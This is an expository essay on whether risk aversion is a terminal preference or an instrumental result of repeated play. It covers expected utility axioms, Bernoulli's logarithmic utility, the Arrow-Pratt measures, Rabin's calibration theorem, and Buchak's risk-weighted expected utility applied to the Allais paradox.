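# Risk aversion: a preference in its own right or a consequence of repeated play

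## What the question asks

Risk aversion is a preference for the less spread out of two gambles with the same average payoff. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) gives the example of a choice between one cup of coffee for certain and an even chance of two cups or none. Both options yield one cup on average, so an agent that looks only at averages has no reason to favour either. Yet the philosopher Lara Buchak, in *Risk and Tradeoffs*, takes it as uncontroversial that many people would rather have $50 than a fair coin toss for $0 or $100.

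Economists, philosophers and biologists have given two broad kinds of answer to why an agent would care which of the two it gets. One is that the agent has a terminal preference for the sure unit, which it holds for its own sake and which needs little or no further explanation. The other is that the preference is instrumental, meaning that the agent holds it because acting on it serves some other end. For example, an agent that faces such choices repeatedly might do better over the whole series if it is cautious in each. Observing a single choice isn't enough to tell which answer is right, because both kinds of agent take the sure unit.

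### Gambles, means and spreads

A gamble is an option whose possible outcomes have known probabilities. The sure unit is also a gamble, with one outcome of probability 1. *What Is Risk Aversion?* (Stefánsson and Bradley, 2017) follows the usual convention of using "risk" when the agent knows the probabilities and "uncertainty" when it does not. A gamble's expected value is the average of its payoffs, measured in units of the good itself and weighted by their probabilities. For the coin, this is ½ × 0 + ½ × 2 = 1.

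The economists Rothschild and Stiglitz (1970), in *Increasing Risk*, gave a precise meaning to "more spread out". A mean-preserving spread moves some of a gamble's probability from the middle outwards in both directions while keeping the mean the same. The sure unit has all its probability at 1, and moving half of it to 0 and half to 2 gives the coin.

Rothschild and Stiglitz proved that two other natural definitions of "riskier" are equivalent. Under the first, a gamble is riskier than another if it amounts to the other plus noise that averages zero whatever the first result was. For example, the coin is the sure unit followed by a side bet that adds or removes one unit. Under the second, a gamble is riskier if no agent with concave utility (a term explained below) ever prefers it to the other.

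Variance, the usual measure of dispersion, does not match these three. One gamble pays nothing with probability 0.2 and 1.25 units with probability 0.8, while another pays 0.5 units with probability 0.8 and 3 units with probability 0.2. Both have a mean of 1, and the second has four times the variance. But an agent that needs half a unit to get through the day, and has no use for more, will take the second because it never pays less than that. Neither gamble is a mean-preserving spread of the other, so no ranking of their riskiness holds for every cautious agent, as one does for the sure unit and the coin.

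### Utility, and two senses of "the same mean"

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. Expected utility theory is the theory that a rational agent maximises the probability-weighted average of these numbers. For the coin, that average is ½u(0) + ½u(2). The agent therefore prefers the sure unit exactly when u(1) is larger than this, which rearranges to

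u(1) − u(0) > u(2) − u(1).

Going from nothing to one unit adds more utility than going from one unit to two. A utility function is concave when each further unit adds less utility than the one before. In expected utility theory, a person is risk averse about a good if and only if their utility function for that good is concave.

If an agent's utility is the square root of the number of units it gets, the sure unit has utility 1 and the coin has expected utility ½ × √0 + ½ × √2, or about 0.71. The coin's certainty equivalent, the sure amount that the agent finds exactly as good, is half a unit, because √½ is also about 0.71. The agent would swap the coin for any sure amount above half a unit, even though the coin pays one unit on average.

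Two gambles can now have "the same mean" in two senses, and it matters a great deal which one a writer has in mind.

| Option, for the square-root agent | Mean in units | Mean in utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Fair coin for 0 or 2 units | 1 | 0.71 |
| Fair coin for 0 or 4 units | 2 | 1 |

Expected utility theory requires the agent to be indifferent between the sure unit and the coin for 0 or 4, because they have the same mean utility. The sure unit and the coin for 0 or 2 have the same mean amount of the good, but the agent may prefer either one or be indifferent, depending on its utility function. So "a rational agent is neutral about risk" is true within the theory if the payoffs are utilities, but false as a general claim about money, food or coffee.

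Much disagreement about risk aversion comes from confusing the two. In *Risk aversion*, a wiki entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, Pablo, Leo and colleagues distinguish them by using "pure" risk aversion only for gambles whose payoffs are in whatever the agent values. They think the pure kind looks irrational under a variety of assumptions. This judgment does not apply to someone who prefers $50 to a coin toss for $100 because the second $50 would do her less good than the first. Below, "the same mean" refers to the mean of the good unless the text says otherwise.

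Another difficulty is what the utility numbers stand for. Stefánsson and Bradley describe the standard way to find them, which goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. The best outcome, 2 units, is given the value 1, and the worst, 0 units, the value 0. The utility of 1 unit is then the chance of 2 units (with nothing otherwise) that the agent finds exactly as good as 1 unit for certain. For the square-root agent that chance is about 0.71, so its utilities differ from the earlier ones only in scale.

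The method derives utility from the agent's choices among gambles, so any dislike of gambling itself affects the utility assigned to 1 unit. Harsanyi (1987), in *Von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities, Risk Taking, and Welfare*, stressed that the theory disregards any utility or disutility from gambling itself, and he thought that others had often misinterpreted the resulting utilities.

Philosophers disagree about how much this matters. Constructivists hold that an agent's preferences define its utility function, so any agent with a utility function is by definition indifferent between options of equal mean utility. Realists hold that utility measures something that exists before the choice, such as how strongly the agent desires each outcome. On that view, the requirement of indifference does not follow from the definition of utility, and two agents with the same strength of desire for each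 outcome could still disagree about the coin.

### The axioms

In 1944 von Neumann and Morgenstern derived expected utility from a few conditions on preferences between gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives a slightly modernised version with four conditions.

*Completeness*: for any two gambles, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.

*Transitivity* means that if an agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it also likes A at least as much as C.

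*Continuity* means that if one option ranks between a better and a worse one, some mixture of those two is exactly as good as the middle option. This makes it possible to find the 0.71 above.

*Independence* means that the agent likes A at least as much as B if and only if it likes a mixture of A with a third option C at least as much as a mixture of B with C in the same proportions.

The argument depends mostly on independence, and most of the controversy about risk concerns it. Suppose an agent prefers a sure 1 unit to a coin toss with an even chance of 2 units. Now suppose another toss comes first. On tails the agent gets nothing either way, and on heads it gets the option it chose. The agent is now choosing between an even chance of 1 unit and a one-in-four chance of 2 units. If it satisfies independence, it must prefer the even chance of 1 unit, because it preferred the sure unit before.

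The argument for this is that if the new toss lands tails, the choice makes no difference, and if it lands heads, the agent faces the original choice, which it has already decided. The argument against it is that one option in the original choice guaranteed the agent something, and neither option in the new choice does. An agent that cares about having a guarantee might take the sure unit in the original choice and the one-in-four chance of 2 in the new one. No utility function fits both of those choices, but it is not obvious that the agent has made a mistake.

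Expected utility follows from independence in a few steps. The agent finds 1 unit exactly as good as a 0.71 chance of 2 units. By independence, if we replace 1 unit with that chance inside a larger gamble, the agent finds the larger gamble just as good as before. Such replacements reduce every gamble over 0, 1 and 2 units to a single overall chance of getting 2 units, and the agent prefers the gamble with the higher chance. That overall chance is the gamble's expected utility. The argument also assumes that the agent doesn't care whether a gamble is settled in one draw or two if the overall chances are the same.

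The four axioms do not fix the number 0.71. An agent could use 0.5 instead and be neutral between the sure unit and the coin, or use 0.3 and prefer the coin, and still satisfy the axioms. Expected utility theory therefore allows risk aversion about any good, but the axioms do not explain why an agent has it.

### Three things that "terminal" can mean

Someone who calls risk aversion a terminal preference may have any of three quite different attitudes in mind, each with an instrumental counterpart.

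A person may turn down a gamble because she values further goods less. One of the coffee drinkers in the Stanford Encyclopedia loves coffee but cannot tolerate more than one cup, so she takes a sure cup over a gamble that could give her two. Stefánsson and Bradley retell a story by the philosopher Bengt Hansson in which a professional gambler refuses to stake his one copy of a beloved book on an even chance of three copies or none. A decision analyst tells him that he must be averse to risk. The gambler replies that he has trained himself out of risk aversion, and that extra copies are worth almost nothing to him.

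In these cases, how much the agent values each quantity of the good is basic, and its caution follows from that. The agent need not have any feelings about risk. In the instrumental version, the agent wants the good for its uses. Buchak's Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little else to buy, so once the first $50 has bought the ticket, a second $50 matters less to her. Losses can work in a similar way. Stefánsson (2018) considers an agent that turns down an even bet to win $200 or lose $100, which seems reasonable if losing $100 would hurt more than winning $200 would please.

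An agent may value safety itself, caring about the chances as well as about what it ends up with. The French economist Maurice Allais proposed in 1953 that people weigh a gamble's riskiness, measured by the spread and skew of its results, alongside its expected utility. Stefánsson and Bradley argue that attitudes to risk are desires about how chances are distributed, and that people hold these desires for their own sake.

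One way to look for such a desire is to hold the outcome fixed and vary the odds that led to it. In another paper, Stefánsson and Bradley imagine someone who wins a lottery and then learns that the chance of winning was one in ten billion, and they ask whether the low odds matter to her. An agent that answers yes cares about chances even when it knows how things turned out. An agent with only an instrumental desire for safety would want it for what it brings, such as a quiet night or the ability to plan. Regret is a borderline case. An agent might avoid the coin because getting nothing would feel worse after it had turned down a sure unit. "Nothing, with regret" is then a different outcome from plain nothing, so the agent's caution is about outcomes.

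Risk aversion may be a basic attitude to how ends are pursued. Buchak's Bob enjoys his second $50 as much as his first, but still prefers a guaranteed $50 to a coin toss for $100 or nothing. On her theory, he gives the worse outcome extra weight, and this weighting is neither a belief about the odds nor a desire for safety. In one of her examples, an agent that values every dollar equally finds an even chance of $100 worth only $25. The same weighting would make the coin toss for 0 or 2 units worth half a unit. The square-root agent values the toss at half a unit too, but because it values each extra unit less than the one before.

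The risk attitude in Buchak's theory is terminal in the sense used above, because it does not derive from any further end, although she presents the theory as an account of instrumental rationality because it concerns the choice of means. Risk aversion is instrumental when it serves as a working rule. An agent might give extra weight to bad outcomes because it has found, or its designers or ancestors "found" by trial and error, that agents who do so end up with more of what they want.

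### Three kinds of repetition

Many instrumental explanations of caution rest on the fact that choices recur, and the rounds can combine in more than one way.

In *additive repetition* the agent sums its gains and losses. Ten tosses of the coin give it two units for each head, and the alternative is ten units for certain. A colleague of the economist Paul Samuelson had this kind of series in mind when he refused a single bet with even odds of winning $200 or losing $100 but said he would take a hundred such bets.

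In *multiplicative repetition*, each result multiplies the wealth that the agent carries from round to round, as when an investor reinvests all the proceeds each year. The payoffs 0, 1 and 2 then act as factors, so a 2 doubles the agent's wealth and a 1 leaves it unchanged.

A bad result can also end play. A forager that finds no food may starve, and a gambler without a stake has to leave the table. The agent then loses its later rounds as well as the present payoff. This can happen whether payoffs add or multiply. When they multiply, a factor of 0 ends play.

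These differences may change whether caution is beneficial, so anyone who argues that repetition favours caution, or removes the need for it, has to specify how one round affects the next.

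## Risk aversion as the falling value of further gains

Economists usually explain risk aversion without appealing to repetition. On their account, an agent has preferences about outcomes but no separate attitude to risk. Each further gain is worth less to the agent than the last, which is reason enough for caution even if the agent never faces another gamble.

### Bernoulli's account

The idea goes back to the Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli, whose *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* appeared in Latin in 1738 and in English in 1954. Mathematicians of his day valued a gamble at its expected value, which makes it worth the same to everyone. Bernoulli imagined a very poor man with a lottery ticket that gives an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing. He thought this man could sensibly sell the ticket for 9,000 ducats, and that a rich man would be unwise not to buy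 it at that price. Both men know the odds and the prize, but the money would do more good to the poor man than to the rich man.

Bernoulli proposed that a small gain adds utility in inverse proportion to what a person already owns. A gain of dx adds b·dx/x for a person with wealth x, where b is a constant, and summing these additions gives a logarithmic curve. His argument compares two men and does not mention gambling. One has a fortune of 100,000 ducats, the other has 100,000 half-ducats, and each spends his whole income from it. A ducat is worth as much to the first man as a half-ducat is to the second, so a gain of one ducat gives the second man twice as much utility.

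To value a gamble, Bernoulli averaged the utilities of the possible final levels of wealth and found the certain wealth with the same utility. Suppose two players with 100 ducats each stake 50 on a fair toss. Each will finish with 50 or 150 ducats. With logarithmic utility, this gamble is worth the same as having √(50 × 150), or just under 87 ducats, for certain. Entering the fair game therefore leaves each player worse off by the equivalent of more than 13 ducats. A player who starts with 200 ducats and stakes the same 50 is worse off by a little over 6.

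Bernoulli's cousin Nicolas posed the puzzle that prompted the theory. Peter tosses a coin until it lands heads, and pays Paul one ducat if that happens on the first toss, two if on the second, four if on the third, and so on. Each possible ending adds half a ducat to the expected value, so the total is infinite, yet any reasonable man would gladly sell his place for 20 ducats. Under Bernoulli's rule, the game is worth about 3 ducats to someone who owns 10 and about 6 to someone who owns 1,000. Gabriel Cramer, another Swiss mathematician, had reached a similar solution in 1728 with a square-root curve.

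Concave utility also explains why insurance can benefit both parties. In Bernoulli's example, the merchant Caius has goods worth 10,000 rubles at sea on a route where five ships in a hundred sink. An insurer asks 800 rubles, although the expected loss is 500. Caius should pay if his other wealth is below about 5,043 rubles, and the insurer can sensibly accept the risk if it has more than about 14,243.

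Spreading goods across ships has a similar benefit. Another merchant has 4,000 ducats at home and 8,000 ducats' worth of goods abroad, and one ship in ten sinks. The goods are worth 6,751 ducats to him if they travel in one ship and 7,033 if they are split between two, though their expected value is 7,200 either way. Neither merchant needs to dislike risk itself to act as Bernoulli advises.

### The modern version

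Bernoulli assumed that a sensible person chooses by averaging utilities. Von Neumann and Morgenstern gave a reason for this by showing that any agent that satisfies their axioms chooses as if it averages utilities. For such an agent, probabilities matter only as weights on outcomes, so its choices can be explained without a separate attitude to risk. Someone who believes in a separate attitude has to find choices that violate the axioms but still look reasonable. The best-known candidates come from choice problems that Allais devised.

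Another advantage is that the account needs only one utility curve for each agent. A few choices are enough to estimate the curve, which then has to fit the insurance the agent buys, the investments it makes and the bets it refuses.

Johanna Thoma, in *Risk Aversion and the Long Run*, works through a case in which the agent's utility is the square root of its wealth. The agent has $100, and someone offers it a bet with even odds of winning $200 or losing $100. Accepting has an expected utility of ½ × √0 + ½ × √300, or about 8.66, and refusing has a utility of √100 = 10. The agent should refuse, even though it would gain $50 on average by accepting. Holding the bet is as good as having $75 for certain, so the agent would pay up to $25 to get out of it.

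The refusal depends heavily on the agent's wealth. At $100, the bet could leave it with nothing, and the square-root curve is steepest near zero. The agent accepts the bet at any wealth above $112.50, and with $10,000 it values the bet at $49.44, almost the full $50. Bernoulli's logarithmic agent accepts only above $200.

### Absolute and relative risk aversion

A natural way to measure caution is by how sharply the utility curve bends, which is its second derivative, u″. But Crawford (1991), in *Arrow-Pratt Characterization of Comparative Risk Aversion*, points out that this number changes with the scale of utility. Multiplying every utility by ten makes u″ ten times as large without changing a single choice. John Pratt and Kenneth Arrow, two American economists, solved the problem by dividing by the slope, u′:

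absolute risk aversion: A(w) = −u″(w) / u′(w)

relative risk aversion: R(w) = w × A(w)

Pratt (1964), in *Risk Aversion in the Small and in the Large*, related this measure to the risk premium, which is a gamble's expected value minus its certainty equivalent. For a small gamble, the premium is roughly half of A(w) times the variance. With $10,000, the square-root agent has an absolute risk aversion of 1/20,000, and the variance of the $200/$100 bet is 22,500. Half their product is about 56 cents, which is the difference between the bet's expected value of $50 and its certainty equivalent of $49.44.

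Absolute risk aversion concerns amounts of money, and relative risk aversion concerns shares of wealth. Suppose an agent divides its wealth between a safe asset and a risky one with a higher average return. If its absolute risk aversion is constant, it puts the same number of dollars into the risky asset however rich it becomes, and if its absolute risk aversion decreases as it gets richer, it puts in more dollars. If its relative risk aversion is constant, it puts in the same share of its wealth, and if its relative risk aversion decreases as it gets richer, the share grows.

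| Utility function | Absolute risk aversion | Relative risk aversion | Holding of the risky asset as wealth grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| −e^(−kw), exponential | k, constant | kw, increasing | Same number of dollars |
| √w | 1/(2w), decreasing | ½, constant | Same share of wealth |
| log w | 1/w, decreasing | 1, constant | Same share of wealth |

In *Another Type of Risk Aversion*, Zeckhauser and Keeler (1970) report Pratt's view that many people would feel they ought to pay less to insure against a given risk as their assets grow. Such a person should have decreasing absolute risk aversion, which rules out an exponential utility function.

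Zeckhauser and Keeler were interested in a different pattern, in which someone who would pay $130 to insure against a one-in-ten chance of losing $1,000 would probably pay more than $260 to insure against the same chance of losing $2,000. All three functions in the table have this property. Conversely, halving the stakes of a small gamble cuts its variance, and so its risk premium, to about a quarter. Bernoulli had noticed that the old rule of expected value stays approximately valid "in games of insignificant moment". The theory therefore predicts that people are nearly risk-neutral about small bets, and its critics have attacked this prediction.

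### Two readings of utility

Whether a concave curve explains an agent's caution depends on whether realists or constructivists are right about utility.

Bernoulli and Cramer wrote as realists about utility, and Cramer spoke of the pleasure that a sum of money causes. If utility measures how good outcomes are, concave utility is a genuine explanation of risk aversion, because it could be false. It would fail for Buchak's Bob, who enjoys his second $50 as much as his first. Bernoulli's comparison of the two fortunes supports the shape of the curve without relying on gambles.

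For a constructivist, saying that an agent refuses the coin bet because its utility is concave comes close to restating that it tends to refuse such bets. The curve can still predict further choices, but it doesn't identify what causes them.

A utility curve fitted to a person's choices doesn't show whether those choices come from his circumstances or his tastes. In one of Bernoulli's examples, a rich prisoner has 2,000 ducats and needs another 2,000 to buy his freedom. He might well stake everything on an even chance of 4,000 ducats or nothing, or even accept worse odds. His utility curve would bend upwards, because the second 2,000 ducats adds more utility than the first. A free man with 2,000 ducats who cares about little except owning a certain painting, which costs 4,000, could make exactly the same choices and have the same curve. A pardon would change the prisoner's curve, because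 it comes from his need to buy his freedom, while the collector's comes from his love of the painting.

A theory that infers utility only from choices cannot distinguish these two men. It also can't always distinguish an agent who values further money less from one who is averse to risk itself, because the same concave curve can fit both if their choices satisfy the axioms. The constructivist reading is therefore adequate for predicting choices, but it can't show whether an agent's risk aversion is terminal or instrumental.

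### Rabin's calibration theorem

The economist Matthew Rabin raised a different problem in 2000. He assumed that the agent maximises expected utility and has a concave utility curve. He then showed that a utility curve bent enough to explain caution about small bets implies absurd caution about large ones.

Consider again the even-odds bet to win $200 or lose $100, which Samuelson's colleague refused. Suppose an agent with present wealth w would refuse it at every level of wealth.

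1. Because the agent refuses at w, winning $200 would add no more utility than losing $100 would remove. The gain contains twice as many dollars as the loss, so the average dollar gained is worth at most half the average dollar lost.
2. The agent would also refuse at w + 200. The average dollar between w + 200 and w + 400 is therefore worth at most half the average dollar between w + 100 and w + 200. Since utility is concave, the latter is worth no more than the average dollar between w and w + 200.
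3. The same reasoning applies at w + 400, w + 600 and so on, so the average worth of a dollar at least halves with each further $200. After $2,000 it has halved ten times, and a dollar is worth at most 1/1,024, or about 0.1%, of what it was worth at the start. Thoma gives a looser bound of 0.2%.
4. Let the utility of the first $200 gained be 1. The next $200 adds at most ½, the next at most ¼, and the total never reaches 2, however much the agent wins.
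5. By step 1, losing $100 costs at least 1. Losing $200 costs at least 2, because the second $100 lost is worth at least as much as the first. The agent must therefore refuse *every* even-odds bet in which it could lose $200, whatever the prize.

Refusing smaller bets has similar consequences. In an example by Rabin and the economist Richard Thaler, an agent at any level of wealth refuses a bet with even odds of winning $11 or losing $10. The value of an extra dollar must then fall to at most 10/11 of its previous level with each $21 gained, and so to at most about 1% after $1,000. Such an agent turns down any even-odds bet with a possible loss of $100, even if it could win a billion dollars.

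Hardly anyone behaves like this. People who refuse the $11/$10 bet also buy shares and start businesses, so the falling value of money can't explain why they refuse it. Rabin's objection applies only to bets of this size. In *Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion* (2000), he accepts that the falling value of money probably explains much of our aversion to large financial risks.

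### Does the agent refuse at every level of wealth?

The theorem assumes that the agent would refuse the bet at every level of wealth. A person has only one level of wealth at a time, and we can't infer from her refusal at that level what she would do at others. The square-root agent refuses at $100 and accepts at $113, and nothing absurd follows. A defender of expected utility theory can therefore say that a refusal reflects something about the person's present position, such as a bill due tomorrow.

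Stefánsson, in *Is risk aversion irrational?*, suggests that readers test the assumption by asking whether their answer to the $200/$100 bet would change if they had paid $10,000 less, or $20,000 more, off their mortgage. Readers who refuse the bet and would still refuse it in both cases would refuse it over the whole range of wealth that a hundred such bets could produce. Samuelson's result about accepting a long series of bets requires refusal over that range.

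The problem arises even if the agent refuses the small bet only at wealth levels from $200 below its present level to $1,800 above it, and may accept it anywhere else. Refusing at w − 200 means that the third $100 lost is worth at least 2 on the scale used above, so the full $300 is worth at least 4. The first $2,000 gained is worth less than 2, and each further $200 is worth at most 1/512. The agent must therefore refuse an even chance of losing $300 or winning $200,000. It could avoid this only if it started accepting the small bet after becoming slightly richer or poorer. That is plausible for someone with an urgent bill, but not as a general account of why people refuse small bets.

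Bernoulli counted a person's ability to earn as part of their wealth. A beggar who makes 10 ducats a year would hardly give up begging in exchange for 50, so his wealth is more than the money he has. On this definition, almost nobody's wealth is near the $200 below which Bernoulli's logarithmic agent refuses the bet, so the fact that many people have little money does little to explain why people refuse it.

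Another reply is that the axioms leave open what the outcomes are. If the agent's utility depends on gains and losses from its current wealth, rather than on final wealth, becoming $200 richer resets the starting point, and step 3 no longer follows. This avoids the theorem but gives up Bernoulli's explanation, because the agent now values the same final wealth differently depending on whether it got there by a gain or a loss.

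Safra and Segal show in *Calibration Results for Non-Expected Utility Theories* that similar arguments apply to many rivals of expected utility, so giving up expected utility does not necessarily avoid the problem either.

### Is caution about small bets a mistake?

Defenders of the orthodox view can also accept Rabin's result and argue that people who refuse small favorable bets are making a mistake. In *Fretting about Modest Risks Is a Mistake*, Rabin and Bazerman (2019) argue that the intuitive way of handling small risks, one at a time, serves people badly by their own standards. They do not ask people to change their underlying preferences about risk. They advise readers to stop buying extended warranties, which pay out only about 20% of what they collect in premiums, and to ignore risk wherever the worst outcome would be affordable. They still recommend insurance against life-changing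 losses, such as liability for a serious car crash, and agree with Bernoulli on this point.

Some of their evidence comes from an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who asked people to make two choices together. The first was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of gaining $1,000. The second was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. In the first choice 84% took the sure gain, and in the second 87% took the gamble. Together, those two options give a 75% chance of losing $760 and a 25% chance of gaining $240. The two options that most people rejected give a 75% chance of losing $750 and a 25% chance of gaining $250, which is $10 better either way. When Rabin and the economist Georg Weizsäcker later showed people the combined options directly, using smaller stakes, nobody chose the worse pair.

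This is good evidence that people overlook how their choices combine, and that some of their caution is not a considered preference. It is weaker evidence about the single $200/$100 bet, because there is no second choice to overlook. Rabin and Bazerman reply that a lifetime contains thousands of other risky choices, whose gains and losses will mostly cancel out. So their case against refusing one small bet depends on whether a person should evaluate it together with all the others.

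## Risk aversion as a way of pursuing ends

Rabin and Bazerman regard most refusals of small bets with a positive average payoff as mistakes. Buchak thinks an agent can refuse such bets without making a mistake, even if it values each additional dollar as much as the last. In her view, expected utility theory leaves out one of the things an agent has to decide before it can choose.

Buchak treats decision theory as an account of instrumental rationality, the choice of good means to one's ends. Expected utility theory leaves it to the agent how much to value each outcome and how likely to consider it. These judgments don't settle the choice between a guarantee of something fairly good and a chance of something much better. The agent also needs a view on how far a good worst case can make up for a lower average. Expected utility theory requires every agent to go by average utility and ignore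 how widely the results are spread.

Buchak thinks a rational agent could give many answers besides this one. Two agents can both want as much money as possible, value every dollar equally and agree about the odds. One may think the best way to pursue this aim is to secure a moderate sum, while the other thinks it is to take a small chance of a large one. Buchak claims that rationality allows different ways of making this tradeoff, just as it allows different utility functions.

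### The risk function

Take a gamble with a worse outcome x₁ and a better outcome x₂, and let p be the probability of the better one. Its expected utility is the utility of the worse outcome plus the possible improvement, weighted by p:

EU = u(x₁) + p × [u(x₂) − u(x₁)]

Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility (REU) replaces p with r(p), where r is the agent's risk function:

REU = u(x₁) + r(p) × [u(x₂) − u(x₁)]

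The function r runs from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1 and never falls as p rises. If r(p) = p, the two formulas agree. If r is convex, meaning that it gets steeper as p rises, a possible improvement gets less weight than its probability, and the agent is risk averse. In the extreme case, r is 0 for every p below 1, and the agent considers only the worst outcome.

Suppose that r(p) = p² and that utility equals the number of units. A fair coin flip for 0 or 2 units is then worth 0 + 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, while the sure unit is worth 1. The agent takes the sure unit even though a second unit would do it as much good as the first.

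For gambles with more outcomes, the agent starts with the worst outcome and adds the increase from each outcome to the next better one, multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of getting at least the better outcome. One of Buchak's example gambles pays $1 with probability ½, $2 with probability ¼ and $4 with probability ¼. Its expected value is 1 + ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 = $2. With r(p) = p² and linear utility, its REU is 1 + ¼ × 1 + 1/16 × 2, or about $1.38.

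When utility is linear, an agent with r(p) = p² values a gamble at the expected value of the lower result from two independent plays, because the chance that both results reach a given level is the square of the chance that a single result does. Two tosses of the coin both give 2 units a quarter of the time, and otherwise the lower result is 0, so the agent values the gamble at 0.5 units.

Someone buying links for a two-link chain has an instrumental reason to rank types of link this way, because the chain is only as strong as its weaker link. Buchak's agent has no such reason, since it plays once and keeps the result, but it still uses these weights.

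In a review of Buchak's *Risk and Rationality*, Ahmed calculates that this risk function gives the worse result of a fair toss a weight of ¾ and the better result ¼. An agent with this function refuses a fair toss to win or lose $1, and would pay up to 50 cents to avoid it. Adding 67 cents to the losing side would make the toss acceptable, but it would take $2 on the winning side to do the same.

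The agent gives the worse result more weight, but not because he thinks it more likely. A pessimist might believe that the coin tends to land against him, whichever side he bets on. One of Buchak's axioms rules this out by requiring the agent's probabilities to stay the same whatever is at stake. She says that r measures "how an agent structures the realization of his aims" and denies that it is a desire for more or less risk.

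John Quiggin, David Schmeidler and other economists had already proposed rules with this mathematical form in the 1980s. Buchak's version keeps the agent's beliefs separate from its decision weights. She gives axioms under which an agent's preferences determine its probabilities, its risk function and, apart from the choice of scale, its utilities.

The theory also allows the caution about small bets that caused trouble for concave utility. With r(p) = p² and linear utility, an even-odds bet to win $200 or lose $100 is worth −$100 + ¼ × $300 = −$25, so the agent refuses it at every level of wealth. The agent still accepts an even-odds bet that risks $200 if the prize is more than $600, so Rabin's absurd refusals don't follow. These calculations assume that the rest of the agent's wealth is certain. An agent with many bets has to value their total, which can change whether it accepts a particular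 bet.

### The Allais preferences

Allais found a pair of choices that can show whether an agent has a convex risk function or a concave utility function, which refusing a single bet can't. A lottery draws one of a hundred numbered tickets, and the agent chooses first between L1 and L2, then between L3 and L4.

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $0 | $5 million | $0 |
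| L2 | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| L3 | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| L4 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |

Most people prefer L1 to L2, because they will probably win nothing either way and a 10% chance of $5 million looks better than an 11% chance of $1 million. They also prefer L4 to L3, because L4 guarantees $1 million and L3 might leave them with nothing.

No utility function fits both preferences. Preferring L1 to L2 requires

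0.10u($5m) + 0.90u($0) > 0.11u($1m) + 0.89u($0),

and subtracting 0.89u($0) from both sides leaves

0.10u($5m) + 0.01u($0) > 0.11u($1m).

Preferring L4 to L3 requires

u($1m) > 0.89u($1m) + 0.10u($5m) + 0.01u($0),

and subtracting 0.89u($1m) from both sides leaves

0.11u($1m) > 0.10u($5m) + 0.01u($0).

The two results contradict each other whatever values u takes. The proof uses only the two preferences, so it holds whether utility measures strength of desire or merely summarises choices.

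REU can fit them. Let nothing, $1 million and $5 million have utilities 0, 1 and 2, and let r(p) = p² again.

| Lottery | Expected utility | REU |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0.20 | 0.0200 |
| L2 | 0.11 | 0.0121 |
| L3 | 1.09 | 0.9901 |
| L4 | 1.00 | 1.0000 |

For L3, the agent has a 99% chance of at least $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million, so the REU is 0.99² × 1 + 0.1² × 1. In both choices, the chance of winning something is one percentage point higher with the safer lottery. Going from 10% to 11% raises r by 0.0021, while going from 99% to 100% raises it by 0.0199, more than nine times as much. Buchak describes risk-averse agents as preferring to "get to certainty".

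A convex risk function does not guarantee the Allais preferences. With r(p) = p², and the utility of $0 set at zero, an agent has them only if the utility of $5 million is between 1.21 and 2.99 times that of $1 million. An agent that valued every dollar equally would value L3 at about 1.02 times the sure million, and so would choose L3. With r(p) = p³, even that agent would have the Allais preferences. We therefore can't tell from a person's answers to the two questions how much of their caution comes from the risk function and how much from the falling value of each extra dollar.

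### The charge of inconsistency

In another review of Buchak's book, *Risk and Rationality*, Briggs (2015) lists three ways to respond to the Allais preferences. We can give up expected utility theory (as Buchak does), call the preferences irrational, or describe the outcomes differently so that the theory fits.

Ahmed presents the case that such risk aversion is irrational. Suppose the agent with r(p) = p² is about to choose between L3 and L4. If it knew that the ticket drawn was between 1 and 11, L3 would give it a 10/11 chance of $5 million, with an REU of about 1.65, compared with 1 for L4. If it knew that the ticket was between 12 and 100, the two lotteries would be equally good. So the agent regards L3 as better in one case and no worse in the other, yet it chooses L4.

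This violates a principle that Ahmed calls event-wise dominance, which says that one option is better than another overall if it is at least as good whichever of several events occurs and better in some of them. In his example, you prefer lottery ticket X to lottery ticket Y, and someone offers you a choice between two coin tosses. The first gives you X on heads, the second gives you Y on heads, and both give you the same other prize on tails. It seems obvious that you should take the first.

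Buchak accepts the principle only when the events are divided as finely as possible. In a ticket-by-ticket comparison, L4 is better on ticket 1 and L3 is better on tickets 2 to 11, so neither dominates. Ahmed replies that whatever makes dominance attractive for single tickets also makes it attractive for groups of tickets.

Buchak's own case against the stricter requirement concerns tradeoffs. Consider an agent that values every dollar equally and gives the better side of a fair coin a weight of one third. It is exactly willing to give up $20 on tails for $10 more on heads in each of these situations:

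- heads pays $0 and tails $170
- heads pays $100 and tails $170
- heads pays $0 and tails $70

But if heads pays $100 and tails $70, it refuses the swap, which would reduce the gamble's value from $80 to $70. This violates expected utility theory, under which the three indifferences imply that an extra $10 on heads is also worth $20 on tails in the fourth situation.

The agent refuses because tails is the worse side in the fourth situation, so the swap would take money from the worst case to improve the best one. Buchak compares this to thinking it acceptable to take $20 from the best-off person to give $10 to the worst-off, but not the other way round. On her axioms, tradeoffs reveal how much an agent values outcomes only if the possible events have the same order, from worst to best, in each gamble.

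The comparison shows that the agent is following a stable and intelligible rule. It doesn't answer Ahmed's objection that the rule leads the agent to reject an option it would accept whichever group the ticket turned out to be in. Such an agent may also pay to avoid free information, or make a series of choices certain to leave it worse off, though this depends on how it plans ahead. Briggs sees drawbacks on both sides and suggests that REU might supplement expected utility theory instead of replacing it, with different ideals of rationality for different circumstances.

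### Putting risk into the outcomes

Ahmed's objection and the Allais proof both depend on the doubtful assumption that winning nothing is the same outcome in every lottery. Someone who draws ticket 1 in L3 has turned down a guaranteed million dollars and won nothing, which may feel much worse than winning nothing in L1. If the outcomes differ, the agent does not contradict itself and can have the Allais preferences while maximising expected utility.

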